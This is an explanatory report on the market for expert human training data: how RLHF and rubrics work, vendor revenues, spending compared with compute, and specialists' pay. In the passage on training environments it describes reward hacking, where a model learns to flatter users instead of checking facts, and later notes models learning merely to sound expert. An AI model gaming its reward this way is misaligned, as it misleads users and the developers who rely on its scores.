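# The industry for expert human preference data and what its growth reveals

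## How human judgments are used to train language models

In the AI industry, human data means the judgments, written answers, grading criteria and practice tasks that people are paid to produce for training and testing AI models. Developers buy much of it from outside firms, which find the people, manage the work and deliver the results. According to *Feeding the machine*, a feature by Dzieza and Field that The Verge ran in December 2025, about five developers account for the vast majority of the billions of dollars spent each year. The people doing the work used to be general crowd workers, but more and more of them are specialists, such as doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers with doctorates, whom the firms hire for their professional or academic expertise.

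The reasons for this spending are open to dispute. Expert judgments may be reliable enough to be worth the price, developers may want ever finer scores whether or not the experts agree with one another, or there may just be many kinds of work to cover. The argument depends on how a person's opinion gets into a model.

### Why text alone is not enough

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in enormous amounts of text, most of it from the web. The result, called a base model, continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling, John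 McCain and the day of the week on which 2009 began. The output contains the right answer, but the unrelated text makes it unsuitable for a product. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, a model that has had further training, responds with two sentences that name Bush and give the dates of his two terms.

This further training is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into three kinds. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learns the question-and-answer format by imitating good examples. Preference fine-tuning then uses people's choices between answers to shape style and other qualities that are hard to put into numbers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest kind, trains the model on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

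Post-training can improve a model substantially. Lambert reports that OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, rose from an average of 35 to 48 on popular benchmarks between two releases that differed little except in their post-training. One explanation is that the base model already has much of the ability and post-training draws it out. If so, a modest amount of well-chosen human input could have a large effect. Lambert expects this explanation to hold only for lighter post-training, since the leading developers now use far more computation for post-training than they did a few years ago.

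### One comparison, from the annotator to the model

The classic method for using human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the form OpenAI set out with its InstructGPT model in 2022. The model first learns to imitate human-written examples. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026) describes thousands of people whom firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired to write the kinds of things a helpful assistant would say and to grade the chatbot's own attempts.

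Imitation is limited because it trains the model towards one particular answer, token by token, without indicating which other answers would have been better or worse. For many requests, people can also recognise a good answer without being able to write down what makes it good. RLHF developed around problems like these, so its basic unit is the preference comparison, in which a person chooses the better of two model outputs.

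Lambert gives two possible replies to a user who writes that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and picking out the one or two points that matter most. An annotator reads both and chooses the warmer reply. In the basic version of the method, the developer keeps only the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected one, without the annotator's reasons or any record of how close the choice was.

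A single human comparison of answers is of little use alone, and people cannot read every answer a model produces during training. So the developer collects many comparisons and uses them to train a reward model, which predicts the score a person would give an answer. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model from the imitation stage, with a small extra layer added so that it outputs a single number for each prompt and answer.

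To get from choices to numbers, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, long before anyone had a chatbot to grade. Write r_A for the score of reply A and r_B for the score of reply B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model currently gives the warm reply a score of 1.5 and the blunt reply a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 annotators would choose the warm reply.

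Training then adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If the annotator chose the warm reply, which the scores already favored, the adjustment is small. If the annotator chose the blunt one, the adjustment is about 2.7 times as large and in the opposite direction, because its size is proportional to the probability the reward model gave to the choice that was not made (0.27 in the first case, 0.73 in the second). A mistaken label can therefore change the scores more than a correct one. Over many similar comparisons, the adjustments cancel out when the gap in scores matches the split in the votes. A gap of 1 is stable if 73 in 100 annotators prefer the warm reply.

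Annotators might split 55 to 45 between two replies because the replies are nearly as good as each other, or because one is clearly better and many annotators got it wrong. The reward model learns the same small gap between their scores either way, since nothing in the formula distinguishes the two cases.

The scores have no meaning on their own. Adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 73 percent, because the formula uses only the difference between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

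In the last step, the language model generates several replies to a new prompt, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights to make the tokens in high-scoring replies more likely. This repeats over many prompts. Because the score is only a stand-in for what people want, optimizing it too hard makes the replies worse even as the score rises. Developers therefore limit how far the model may move from its starting point.

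Annotators' judgments reach the language model indirectly, through a reward model that generalises from them to replies no human has read. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected replies. The language model still learns from human choices, including any flaws in them.

### Answers a program can check, and answers it cannot

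Some tasks need no reward model of this kind. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code to see whether it works. A model can then attempt the same problem repeatedly and learn from the attempts that succeed. Dzieza reports that by about the end of 2024 people in the industry were worried about a plateau, because training on graded answers had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Software engineering was the exception, because automatic checks let models improve by trial and error. Even those checks are partial, since code can run correctly and still be ugly and inefficient.

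Nobody has an equivalent test for a legal brief or a piece of financial analysis. For such work, developers buy grading rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for scoring an output, usually written by a specialist. *Feeding the machine* gives an example from a medical benchmark that OpenAI released. The question is about an unresponsive neighbour, and an answer earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria.

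Rubrics often accompany a training environment, a simulated workplace or program in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. The environment may imitate a food delivery app or a company's sales software, and the model clicks around in it until it finds a way to score well.

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *Feeding the machine* gives the example of a model trained on people's preferences, which may learn to tell users that they have made an excellent point. This is much easier than learning to check facts against reliable sources. It can happen even when annotators are careful, because training can pick up their slight preference for being agreed with.

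Human judgments can also be unreliable. Reliability is the extent to which the same person later, or another equally qualified person, would repeat a judgment. Reliable judgments can still be wrong, since a panel of lawyers could agree completely and all be mistaken. But if two equally good lawyers routinely disagree about which of two contracts is better drafted, a label from one of them mostly reflects which lawyer happened to get the task.

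### Catching failures and ranking quality

Developers ask people to do two things when judging outputs. One is to catch serious failures, such as an answer that recommends a dangerous dose or cites a court case that never happened. The other is to rank outputs that are all acceptable. Lambert gives the example of two answers to a question about sleeping better. The short one advises a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day and a quiet, dark bedroom. The long one has headings, a list for tonight, a list for every day and a note on when to see a clinician. Both are acceptable, and which is better depends on who is asking and how much they want to read.

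Preference comparisons are well suited to ranking answers but poorly suited to catching failures. If a pharmacist is asked which of two answers is better, and both contain the same tenfold dosing error, the pharmacist will pick one, perhaps the more clearly written, and the reward model will learn from that choice. The label doesn't show that both answers were unacceptable. To catch the error, the developer has to ask about each answer separately.

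Lambert describes the outcome reward model, which is built to detect failures and trains on answers individually labeled correct or incorrect, with no need for pairs. But the format of a judgment doesn't determine its use, which depends on the distinction the person is asked to draw. Some researchers have used comparisons to detect failures, by training Bradley–Terry reward models on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. A rubric can both check for failures and judge quality, with one criterion for a fatal omission and another for clear explanation.

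The two uses place very different demands on the annotators. Suppose 95 doctors in 100 would reject an answer with a dangerous dose in favour of a safe one. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a score gap of about 2.9, and if each pair gets a single label, 5 labels in 100 will go against the majority. If the doctors instead choose between two safe and competent answers, and 55 in 100 prefer the first, the gap is 0.2 and 45 labels in 100 go against the majority. These figures are invented, but in general, the finer the difference between two answers, the more the result depends on how consistent the judges are and how many of them the developer is willing to pay.

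Most of the disagreement about expert data concerns fine-grained signals, which are scores meant to separate outputs that differ only slightly in quality. There is little doubt that specialists can spot some failures that laypeople would miss, such as plausible medical advice that is wrong. But doctors may agree about which answers are dangerous without agreeing about which of two sound answers is better, so a developer could have excellent data for the first purpose and close to noise for the second. Whether experts agree on these closer comparisons presumably matters more as models improve, because more of the pairs they judge will contain two acceptable answers.

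### The firms

The firms that supply the judges have changed along with the training methods. Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 as a website where businesses posted small tasks for anyone to take, and thousands of people labelled pictures of dogs and cats there for pennies. Amazon closed it in 2026. Scale AI, which Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded in 2016, refined the approach for self-driving cars, with workers drawing boxes around stop signs and traffic cones. After the launch of ChatGPT, it supplied much of the rating of chatbot answers. Surge AI was the other big supplier of ratings. Its founder, Edwin Chen, had worked at Google, Twitter and Facebook and had been dismayed by the mislabelled data from vendors, so Surge recruited more selectively and paid better, at around $30 an hour. Mercor began in 2023 by matching overseas engineers with technology companies. Early in 2024 Scale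 asked it for 1,200 software engineers to produce training data, and Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, soon decided to deal directly with Scale's customers. Handshake, a job site for students and recent graduates since 2014, entered the business at the start of 2025. That June Meta took a 49 percent stake in Scale and hired away its chief executive, rival developers took their orders elsewhere, and demand at Handshake tripled overnight, according to *Feeding the machine*. Mercor now also sells its data and evaluations to ordinary companies that want to train their own models, as Foody (2026) announced in November in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

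## How much developers spend on human data

*Feeding the machine* warns that nobody has good statistics on what developers spend on human data. Most estimates therefore start from the revenue of the firms that sell it. Those figures come from leaked documents, executives who are raising money, or insiders' guesses, and several turn out to be smaller than they first appear.

### Mercor's revenue

Mercor has the best-documented finances, because reporters saw its internal figures in July 2026. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* put the firm's gross revenue (everything customers pay, before Mercor pays its contractors) at $614 million for the first half of the year. That was 70 percent more than in all of 2025, which puts 2025 at about $360 million. About 91 percent of the first-half revenue, or $559 million, came from companies that build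 foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Mercor has told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers.

The more widely quoted figure, $2 billion, comes from a July post by Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, who said annualised revenue had passed that mark in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). This is a run rate, or one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Revenue for the whole first half of the year annualises to only about $1.2 billion.

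Both numbers can be true, but only if Mercor's June revenue was nearly twice its monthly average for January to May. A run rate of $2 billion means about $167 million in June, which leaves $447 million for the previous five months, or about $89 million a month. Mercor's sales may really have jumped, or a few large orders may have happened to land in June, in which case multiplying by twelve counts them twelve times.

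Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, gives the same $2 billion, on Mercor's word, as "annual recurring revenue". Software companies normally use that term for subscriptions, and it suggests more security than Mercor has. Meta paused its work with the firm after a security breach in March 2026. It had not resumed by late July, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting. (The summary needs some care, since it turns the 70 percent rise over all of 2025 into a rise over the same months of 2025, which would be much slower growth.)

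According to the same summary, Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, and its gross margin, the share left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Of the $614 million, Mercor therefore kept roughly $205 million, which annualises to about $410 million, a fifth of the headline figure. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) made the same point about gross revenue when the $20 billion valuation was still under discussion.

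Gross revenue is the right measure of what developers spend, because a developer that orders a thousand hours of a radiologist's time pays for the radiologist as well as for Mercor's services. Retained revenue is a better measure of what Mercor is worth. Replacing the June run rate with the half-year total therefore lowers the estimate of developers' spending, but the fact that Mercor retains only a third of gross revenue doesn't affect it.

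Earlier figures allow a rough check on the contractors' share of revenue. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, a TechCrunch article from late 2025, reports annualised revenue of about $500 million and payments to contractors of more than $1.5 million a day. Over about 250 working days, those payments come to $375 million, or 75 percent of revenue, which is roughly consistent with a gross margin of 27 percent. Over 365 days, they would come to nearly $550 million, more than Mercor's revenue.

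Mercor's claim about how many experts it pays is less credible. Foody wrote in November 2026 that the firm's network had more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Two thirds of the first half's revenue, about $410 million, would come to around $80 each for five million people over six months. Most people in the network must have signed up but done little or no paid work.

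### The price investors put on it

Foody announced in a November post that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation of $10 billion. Mercor itself received less than $750 million because part of the money was used to buy shares from employees. Riley notes that Mercor has not said how large that part was.

The valuation is 10 times the June run rate, about 16 times the annualised first-half revenue, and about 49 times the annualised revenue that Mercor keeps. Investors presumably paid this because they expected growth and better margins. Mercor forecasts both, according to 茄子. It expects its run rate to reach $2.8 billion by the end of 2026, and its gross margin to reach 46 percent in 2027 and 56 percent in 2030. It also expects to sell more to start-ups and large ordinary companies, so that the builders of foundation models supply less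 than a third of its revenue by 2030.

These are projections by a firm that was raising money. Even if the run rate climbs steadily from $2 billion to $2.8 billion, revenue would be about $1.2 billion in the second half of 2026 and about $1.8 billion for the full year, still below the annual rate Foody announced in July. The full-year figure would also be five times the revenue of 2025, so the business is growing very fast even after these corrections.

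The forecast of a broader customer base matters because the current one is narrow. Appen, an Australian annotation firm, once got 80 percent of its revenue from Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon. Its market value fell from more than $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million by the end of 2025, according to *Feeding the machine*. On a podcast, Foody compared Mercor's dependence on a few buyers to that of the chip designer Nvidia, which gets 61 percent of its revenue from four customers.

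### Handshake, Surge, Scale and Snorkel

Handshake has grown even faster than Mercor. Two people familiar with the firm's finances put its gross annualised revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January 2026, according to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. *Feeding the machine* put the run rate at just over $150 million for November 2025, which implies that revenue more than tripled in the about two months to January.

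That may have happened, given how hard developers were looking for new suppliers. But the January figure is labeled gross, while the November figure isn't labeled gross or net. If Handshake pays out two thirds of its revenue, as Mercor does, it would keep about $180 million of the $550 million, close to November's $150 million. Much of the apparent jump could therefore come from comparing net revenue with gross.

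Surge took in more than $1 billion in 2024, according to press accounts, and no comparable figure has come out for a later year. In 2025 it was considering its first outside investment, $1 billion at a $15 billion valuation. By August 2026 it had been in talks at $25 billion or more, according to *The $500M Side Door*, a Roko's Basilisk newsletter piece on the trade with China. These proposed valuations are poor evidence of what customers spend, because they reflect what the seller hopes for.

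Scale reportedly had revenue of $870 million in 2024 and reportedly expected $2 billion for 2025. The $2 billion is doubtful as a measure of spending on human data, because Scale also builds AI applications and works for governments. Scale told The Verge that its data business and its applications business were each generating nine figures of revenue, which means less than $1 billion each. If Scale meant annual revenue, the data business accounts for less than half of the $2 billion, and the two businesses together don't reach it. Scale declined to comment on the $2 billion on the record. Meta's investment of about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale implies a value of roughly $29 billion for the company, but Meta also got Scale's chief executive, so the price is a poor measure of the data business alone.

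Stanford researchers founded Snorkel in 2019. It sold data-labelling software until 2025, when it switched to selling finished datasets. In *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*, Deutscher (2026) quotes its chief executive, Alex Ratner, as saying that the run rate was $375 million in September 2026, more than 18 times its level about a year earlier, which implies a starting level of around $20 million. The $3.5 billion valuation is a little over nine times the run rate, about the same multiple as Mercor's.

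| Firm | Reported figure | What it measures | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | Gross revenue, first half of 2026 | Leaked documents (The Information) |
| Mercor | $2 billion | Run rate, June 2026 | Its chief executive (Riley) |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion | Gross annualised revenue from AI training, 2026 | Two people familiar with its finances (The Information) |
| Surge | Over $1 billion | Revenue, 2024 | Press reports (*Feeding the machine*) |
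| Scale | $870 million | Revenue from all its businesses, 2024 | Press reports (*Feeding the machine*) |
| Snorkel | $375 million | Run rate, September 2026 | Its chief executive (Deutscher) |

### What Chinese developers buy

Forbes reported on August 5, 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI developers also spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), executives at Tencent and ByteDance gave the estimate to two entrepreneurs, who gave it to Forbes. Both entrepreneurs run data-labelling businesses, according to Roko's Basilisk, so they have an interest in how large the market looks.

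The newsletter's figures for individual firms allow a partial check of the estimate. Mercor took about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers, which is $40 million a year even at the June run rate. AfterQuery, a smaller competitor, has at least $50 million a year in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Together that is about $90 million, so Surge, Turing and others would have to supply more than $400 million for the estimate to be right. They may well do so, since Surge's chief executive has travelled to China to meet developers, but nobody has published the amounts.

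The $500 million covers data labelling broadly, with no separate amount for training environments, and excludes anything Chinese developers pay domestic suppliers. The total may grow. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese customers, according to two people Osawa cites in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

Part of this trade is in ready-made datasets, which a data firm builds once and sells to several buyers. Roko's Basilisk describes them as the products with the best margins. They also make spending a less reliable measure of how much human work was done. If five developers each pay $2 million for the same set of rubrics, they spend $10 million on work that lawyers did once.

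### Two totals that do not match

*Feeding the machine* gives a total of over $10 billion for 2025, based on rough estimates by investors and industry insiders. In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue (2026) puts total spending across vendors at roughly $7 billion a year. DePue has worked at OpenAI and argues for much larger investment in data, so he has no obvious motive to give a low figure. His estimate is also later, and every firm with published figures for both years grew in between, so the two estimates can't be measuring the same thing.

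One explicit difference is that DePue leaves out the work that developers organise themselves. If that were the whole explanation, in-house work would have cost at least $3 billion, and probably much more, since vendors sold less in 2025 than in 2026.

Adding up the firms' revenues gives some idea of which total is more accurate. The latest figures are $2 billion for Mercor, $1 billion for Handshake, about $0.4 billion for Snorkel, $1 billion for Surge and at most $1 billion for Scale's data business. The sum is about $5.4 billion, or $4.6 billion with Mercor's annualised half-year in place of its June run rate. Surge has probably grown since 2024, and the sum excludes Turing, Invisible, Labelbox, Micro1 and many smaller firms, so a total of $7 billion is plausible.

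The same exercise for 2025 gives a total well short of $10 billion. Mercor's gross revenue that year was about $360 million. Handshake had only just passed a run rate of $150 million in November, and Micro1 reported annualised revenue of $100 million in the summer. Even if Surge had doubled its revenue to $2 billion and Scale's data business had earned a full $1 billion, these five firms would have taken in less than $4 billion. In-house work and smaller suppliers would have to account for more than $6 billion. That is possible if the insiders were counting broadly, but nothing published supports it.

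An estimate based on what developers spend is also lower than the Verge total. *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), a white paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites a June 2025 Time article to say that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotation. About five developers account for most of the market, so this suggests a total of more than $5 billion. To reach the Verge total, each would have to spend nearly $2 billion.

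Adding up data firms' revenues can count the same spending twice, because the firms hire through one another. When Scale hired engineers through Mercor, the money for their work passed through both firms. To use invented figures, suppose a developer paid Scale $100 million for coding data and Scale paid Mercor $40 million of that for engineers. The two firms would report $140 million in revenue, although the developer spent only $100 million. Handshake's founder also noticed established data firms coming to him for experts in 2024, before he began selling to developers directly.

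The leaked documents put an upper limit on this error for Mercor. If 91 percent of its first-half revenue came directly from model developers, its other customers, including rival data firms, paid it at most $55 million in total. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for the other firms. Double counting probably inflates the totals less now than it did in 2024, when the newer firms worked largely as recruiters for the older ones.

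Based on these figures, $5 billion to $7 billion a year seems a reasonable estimate of what developers were paying outside firms in mid-2026. None of the totals separates preference comparisons from rubrics, training environments or written examples. They also don't distinguish between spending on finer grades of the same answers and spending on tasks in new professions.

### Human data compared with computing

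In 2025 it became common to claim that human data costs more than the computing power used to train a model. The claim comes from Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They compared the total estimated 2024 revenues of the major data firms, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total computing cost of training leading models released that year, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. The revenues were about 3.1 times the computing cost.

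But the two sums cover very different things. The revenues include everything the data firms sold to any customer, such as Scale's labelling for self-driving cars. The computing cost includes only each model's final training run, which produces the version released to the public. Zhu and Kang say in their footnotes that they leave out the research before that run and the cost of building data centres. Yet they count all the human data that developers bought, including data for experiments and for models that were never released.

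The omitted research accounts for most of the computing cost. Before a final training run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to final runs. If that proportion holds generally, the full computing cost is about ten times the figure Zhu and Kang used, and the ratio of human data costs to computing costs falls from 3.1 to about 0.3.

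Epoch AI has since added two more cases to that of OpenAI in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the stock-market filings of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research computing costs when they went public in Hong Kong. To estimate the cost of the final runs, they calculated chip hours from the number of operations in each model's training and the chips' likely efficiency, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip hour.

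Final runs came to 12.3 percent of research computing at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, against 9.6 percent at OpenAI. Multiplying these shares by the ratio of 3.1 puts the cost of human data at about 0.38, 0.70 and 0.30 times that of research computing. MiniMax's share is high partly because of its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. Without them the share falls to 12.2 percent, though Denain and Wu call this a lower bound. The newer evidence widens the range, but the correction still holds. Human data would cost as much as research computing only if final runs made up 32 percent of the total, and all three central estimates are well below that.

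A cruder comparison doesn't require the ratio. Scale and Surge together took in roughly $1.9 billion in 2024 from all their customers, for all kinds of work. OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on research computing that year.

Vendors' revenues understate spending on human data because they exclude what developers produce in-house. If in-house work had cost as much as the vendors' work, the ratio of 0.3 would double to 0.6. Human data would then be a very large expense, but still a smaller one than computing.

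Zhu and Kang also report that data labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. The labelling figure can't describe the whole market. If it did, Scale and Surge together would have earned only about $21 million in 2023, far too little for the year after ChatGPT appeared, when they supplied most of the ratings. Zhu and Kang attribute the increase largely to Mercor, which had started from almost nothing, and do not expect such rates to continue.

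Their two case studies have a similar problem. MiniMax trained its M1 model with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 examples, using about $500,000 of computing. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much. But $100 is the price of having a person label each example, and MiniMax may have got many of the examples from other models. Denain and Wu estimate that the company spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025, so even the hypothetical $14 million is only a tenth of that. The other case is SkyRL-SQL, a small model that writes database queries. It used $360 of computing and 600 annotations that Zhu and Kang value at $60,000. This shows that a cheap training run can depend on expensive examples, but it is weak evidence about the budget of a large developer.

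Zhu and Kang's comparison is most useful for a developer that adopts methods others have already tested. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who already knows which methods work can skip much of the experimentation. It then pays for little beyond the final training run and the data, so human data may take a much larger share of its budget.

### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI is the only large developer for which both a data budget and a research budget have been reported. It planned to spend about $1 billion on human data in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. Its research and development spending in 2025 was reportedly about $19 billion, so human data would have been about 5 percent of the total. If OpenAI instead spent $2 billion on human data, the amount the Verge total implies for a typical large developer, the share would be about 11 percent.

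The percentage is approximate because both figures come from press reports, and one is planned spending while the other is money already spent. Even so, a company with OpenAI's budget could spend $1 billion on data of uncertain quality without endangering the rest of its research, whereas an order of that size would greatly increase Mercor's or Surge's revenue for the year.

The planned increase to $8 billion amounts to growth of about 52 percent a year. DePue expects spending across the industry to grow much faster, to more than $100 billion a year by 2030, arguing that developers will run out of free text from the web and will have to spend a significant fraction of their computing budgets on data. To reach that level from $7 billion in 2026, spending would have to nearly double every year. At the growth rate in OpenAI's plan, it would reach about $37 billion by 2030.

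## The move to specialists and detailed grading rubrics

Developers pay far more for an hour of annotation than they used to, because they increasingly want doctors, bankers or software engineers to do it. Annotators on Surge's general platform earned around $30 an hour. Mercor, which deals mainly in specialists, paid an average of $85 in October 2025, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors. In November 2026, Mercor advertised an average of $90.

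### What specialists earn

Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for job seekers, divides the work into three levels and gives pay ranges estimated from job listings in early 2026.

| Level | Typical work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Tagging images, checking transcripts, rating chatbot answers as a generalist | $12 to $25 |
| Middle | Writing and judging answers in one subject or language, testing simple code | $25 to $53 |
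| Expert | Judging work in medicine, law, finance, advanced mathematics or software | $75 to $200 or more |

The guide gives an average of about $31 across all levels. Rating chatbot answers was the core job when RLHF began, but the generalists who do it are now at the bottom of the scale with the people who tag images.

Early in 2026, Mercor's site advertised $100 to $200 an hour for emergency physicians, $100 for consultants from the largest firms, and $70 to $110 for software engineers who had worked with AI agents. The site showed 256 recent hires for the engineering job and only 45 for the medical one, so the highest rates go to fairly small groups. The rate in the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) must be much rarer.

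Mercor's average also obscures some much lower-paid work. In late 2025, about 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor at $21 an hour. Dzieza reports that Mercor then ended the project and invited them to do the same job for $16. Around 30,000 people were working through the firm each week around that time. If 5,000 of them earned $21, the other 25,000 would have had to average about $98 for the overall figure to reach $85. Either specialists typically earned closer to $100, or Mercor gives such projects little weight in its average.

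Advertised rates can also exceed what people earn. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a research engineer at an AI company who writes as circe describes a friend who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half his assigned tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25 an hour. If both kinds of task took equal time, he averaged $37.50 an hour. He also earned nothing for a problem that the model solved quickly.

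Most specialists do this work part-time. Mercor says it pays out more than $4 million a day. At $90 an hour, that pays for about 44,000 hours of work a day, or about 5,600 people working full-time. Divided among 30,000 people, those hours average about ten a week each.

### Professions and credentials

*Feeding the machine* reports that vendors named software engineering as the field in most demand, followed by finance and consulting. Work in these fields has high economic value and is relatively easy to check. Law is also popular, though legal work has proved harder to verify. Demand extends to a very wide range of other occupations. Snorkel's chief executive mentioned a request for woodworking, and Dzieza found listings for chefs, archivists, police sergeants and rental-counter clerks. One advertisement sought experts in the humour of North American teenagers. *RL Environments and RL for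 Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that spending on photography, music and design has also picked up.

The firms compete on their experts' credentials. Surge advertises mathematicians with Fields Medals and lawyers who have argued before the Supreme Court, Mercor advertises Goldman Sachs analysts and McKinsey consultants, and Handshake advertises physicists from Berkeley and Stanford. Scale emphasises numbers, advertising more than 700,000 people with degrees. But these advertisements describe the most impressive people in each network, and a customer can't tell from them who graded a particular answer.

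Published datasets are more informative, because their makers state what they required of every contributor. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals for *PRBench*, a Scale AI benchmark of legal and financial questions. The legal professionals all had law degrees, while those in finance needed a master's degree, the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. All had to pass a résumé check and a test. The experts for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, averaged 14 years of experience, according to Kourabi and Patel.

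A weak job market helps the firms find such people. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, employees working a second job in the evenings and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The pay is high for annotation, but many of these workers have few better options.

### xAI's change of staff

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and employs many annotators directly, is the clearest case of a developer replacing generalists with specialists. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 annotators, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). It told staff by email that this was a "strategic pivot" and that it no longer needed most of its generalist tutors, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. At the same time, it announced that it would immediately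 expand its team of specialists tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance.

xAI spent the first months of 2026 recruiting accountants, scientists and even comedians. By June it had paused hiring for these specialist jobs, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). The team still included hundreds of experts a few days later, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) notes. The pause could mean that xAI had enough specialists, that it wanted to save money or that it planned to train Grok differently. The episode shows that one developer considered most of its generalists dispensable, but it is weak evidence that the specialists improved the model.

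OpenAI is also building its own team to reduce its reliance on outside firms, according to Kourabi and Patel. Some general work remains. The people tagging videos for Meta needed no professional training, and Surge's founder says developers keep buying the older kinds of data alongside the new.

### Why general raters were not enough

A layperson can judge whether a diagnosis is clear, polite and confident, but usually can't tell whether it misses a dangerous drug interaction. A reward model trained on laypeople's choices may therefore learn to favour confidence.

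On the Outlier mathematics projects that circe describes, the annotator sets a problem with a single final answer, and the model is given that answer and tries to construct the reasoning that leads to it. The annotator must then find and correct the first wrong line. The model continues from there, and it typically takes up to three or four corrections to reach a sound argument. Only someone who can follow the whole argument can do this, because every line after the error may be valid given what came before.

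In medicine, the errors may be matters of emphasis. Chiao, a clinician who works through Mercor, told ABC 17 News that she steps in when a model's answer is misleading, alarmist or not quite safe. Some of the model's other answers contain points she wouldn't have thought of.

Replacing crowd workers with doctors solves only part of the problem. *Feeding the machine* reports that models judged by experts often just learned to sound more expert. A preference comparison doesn't record the doctor's reasons, so the reward model may learn to favour technical vocabulary. With a rubric, the doctor writes the reasons down beforehand, as separate requirements that someone else can check. This is the main attraction of rubrics for a developer that already has access to experts.

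### Finding tasks that models fail

Specialists also became necessary because models learned to answer the questions that other people could think of. Reinforcement learning favours a model's better attempts at a task over its worse ones, so the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt gets full marks. Developers therefore sometimes order rubrics only for tasks that their model can't yet do, which workers call "stumpers".

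Tasks that models fail have become harder to write. A linguistics expert told The Information that he could find three or four such tasks a week when he was helping to train OpenAI's o3, and one or two a week with GPT-5, which was released in the summer of 2025.

Dzieza describes a linguist whose output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one, if he was lucky, late in 2025. Whatever obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, the model found the right papers. The two accounts are so similar that they may well be about the same man, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. Dzieza adds that the same thing was happening to everyone else on the project, which suggests that the model's ability, rather than a lack of ideas, was slowing him down. The project ended, and five months later he was still without work. The openings he saw were for medical experts, human-resources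 managers and teachers.

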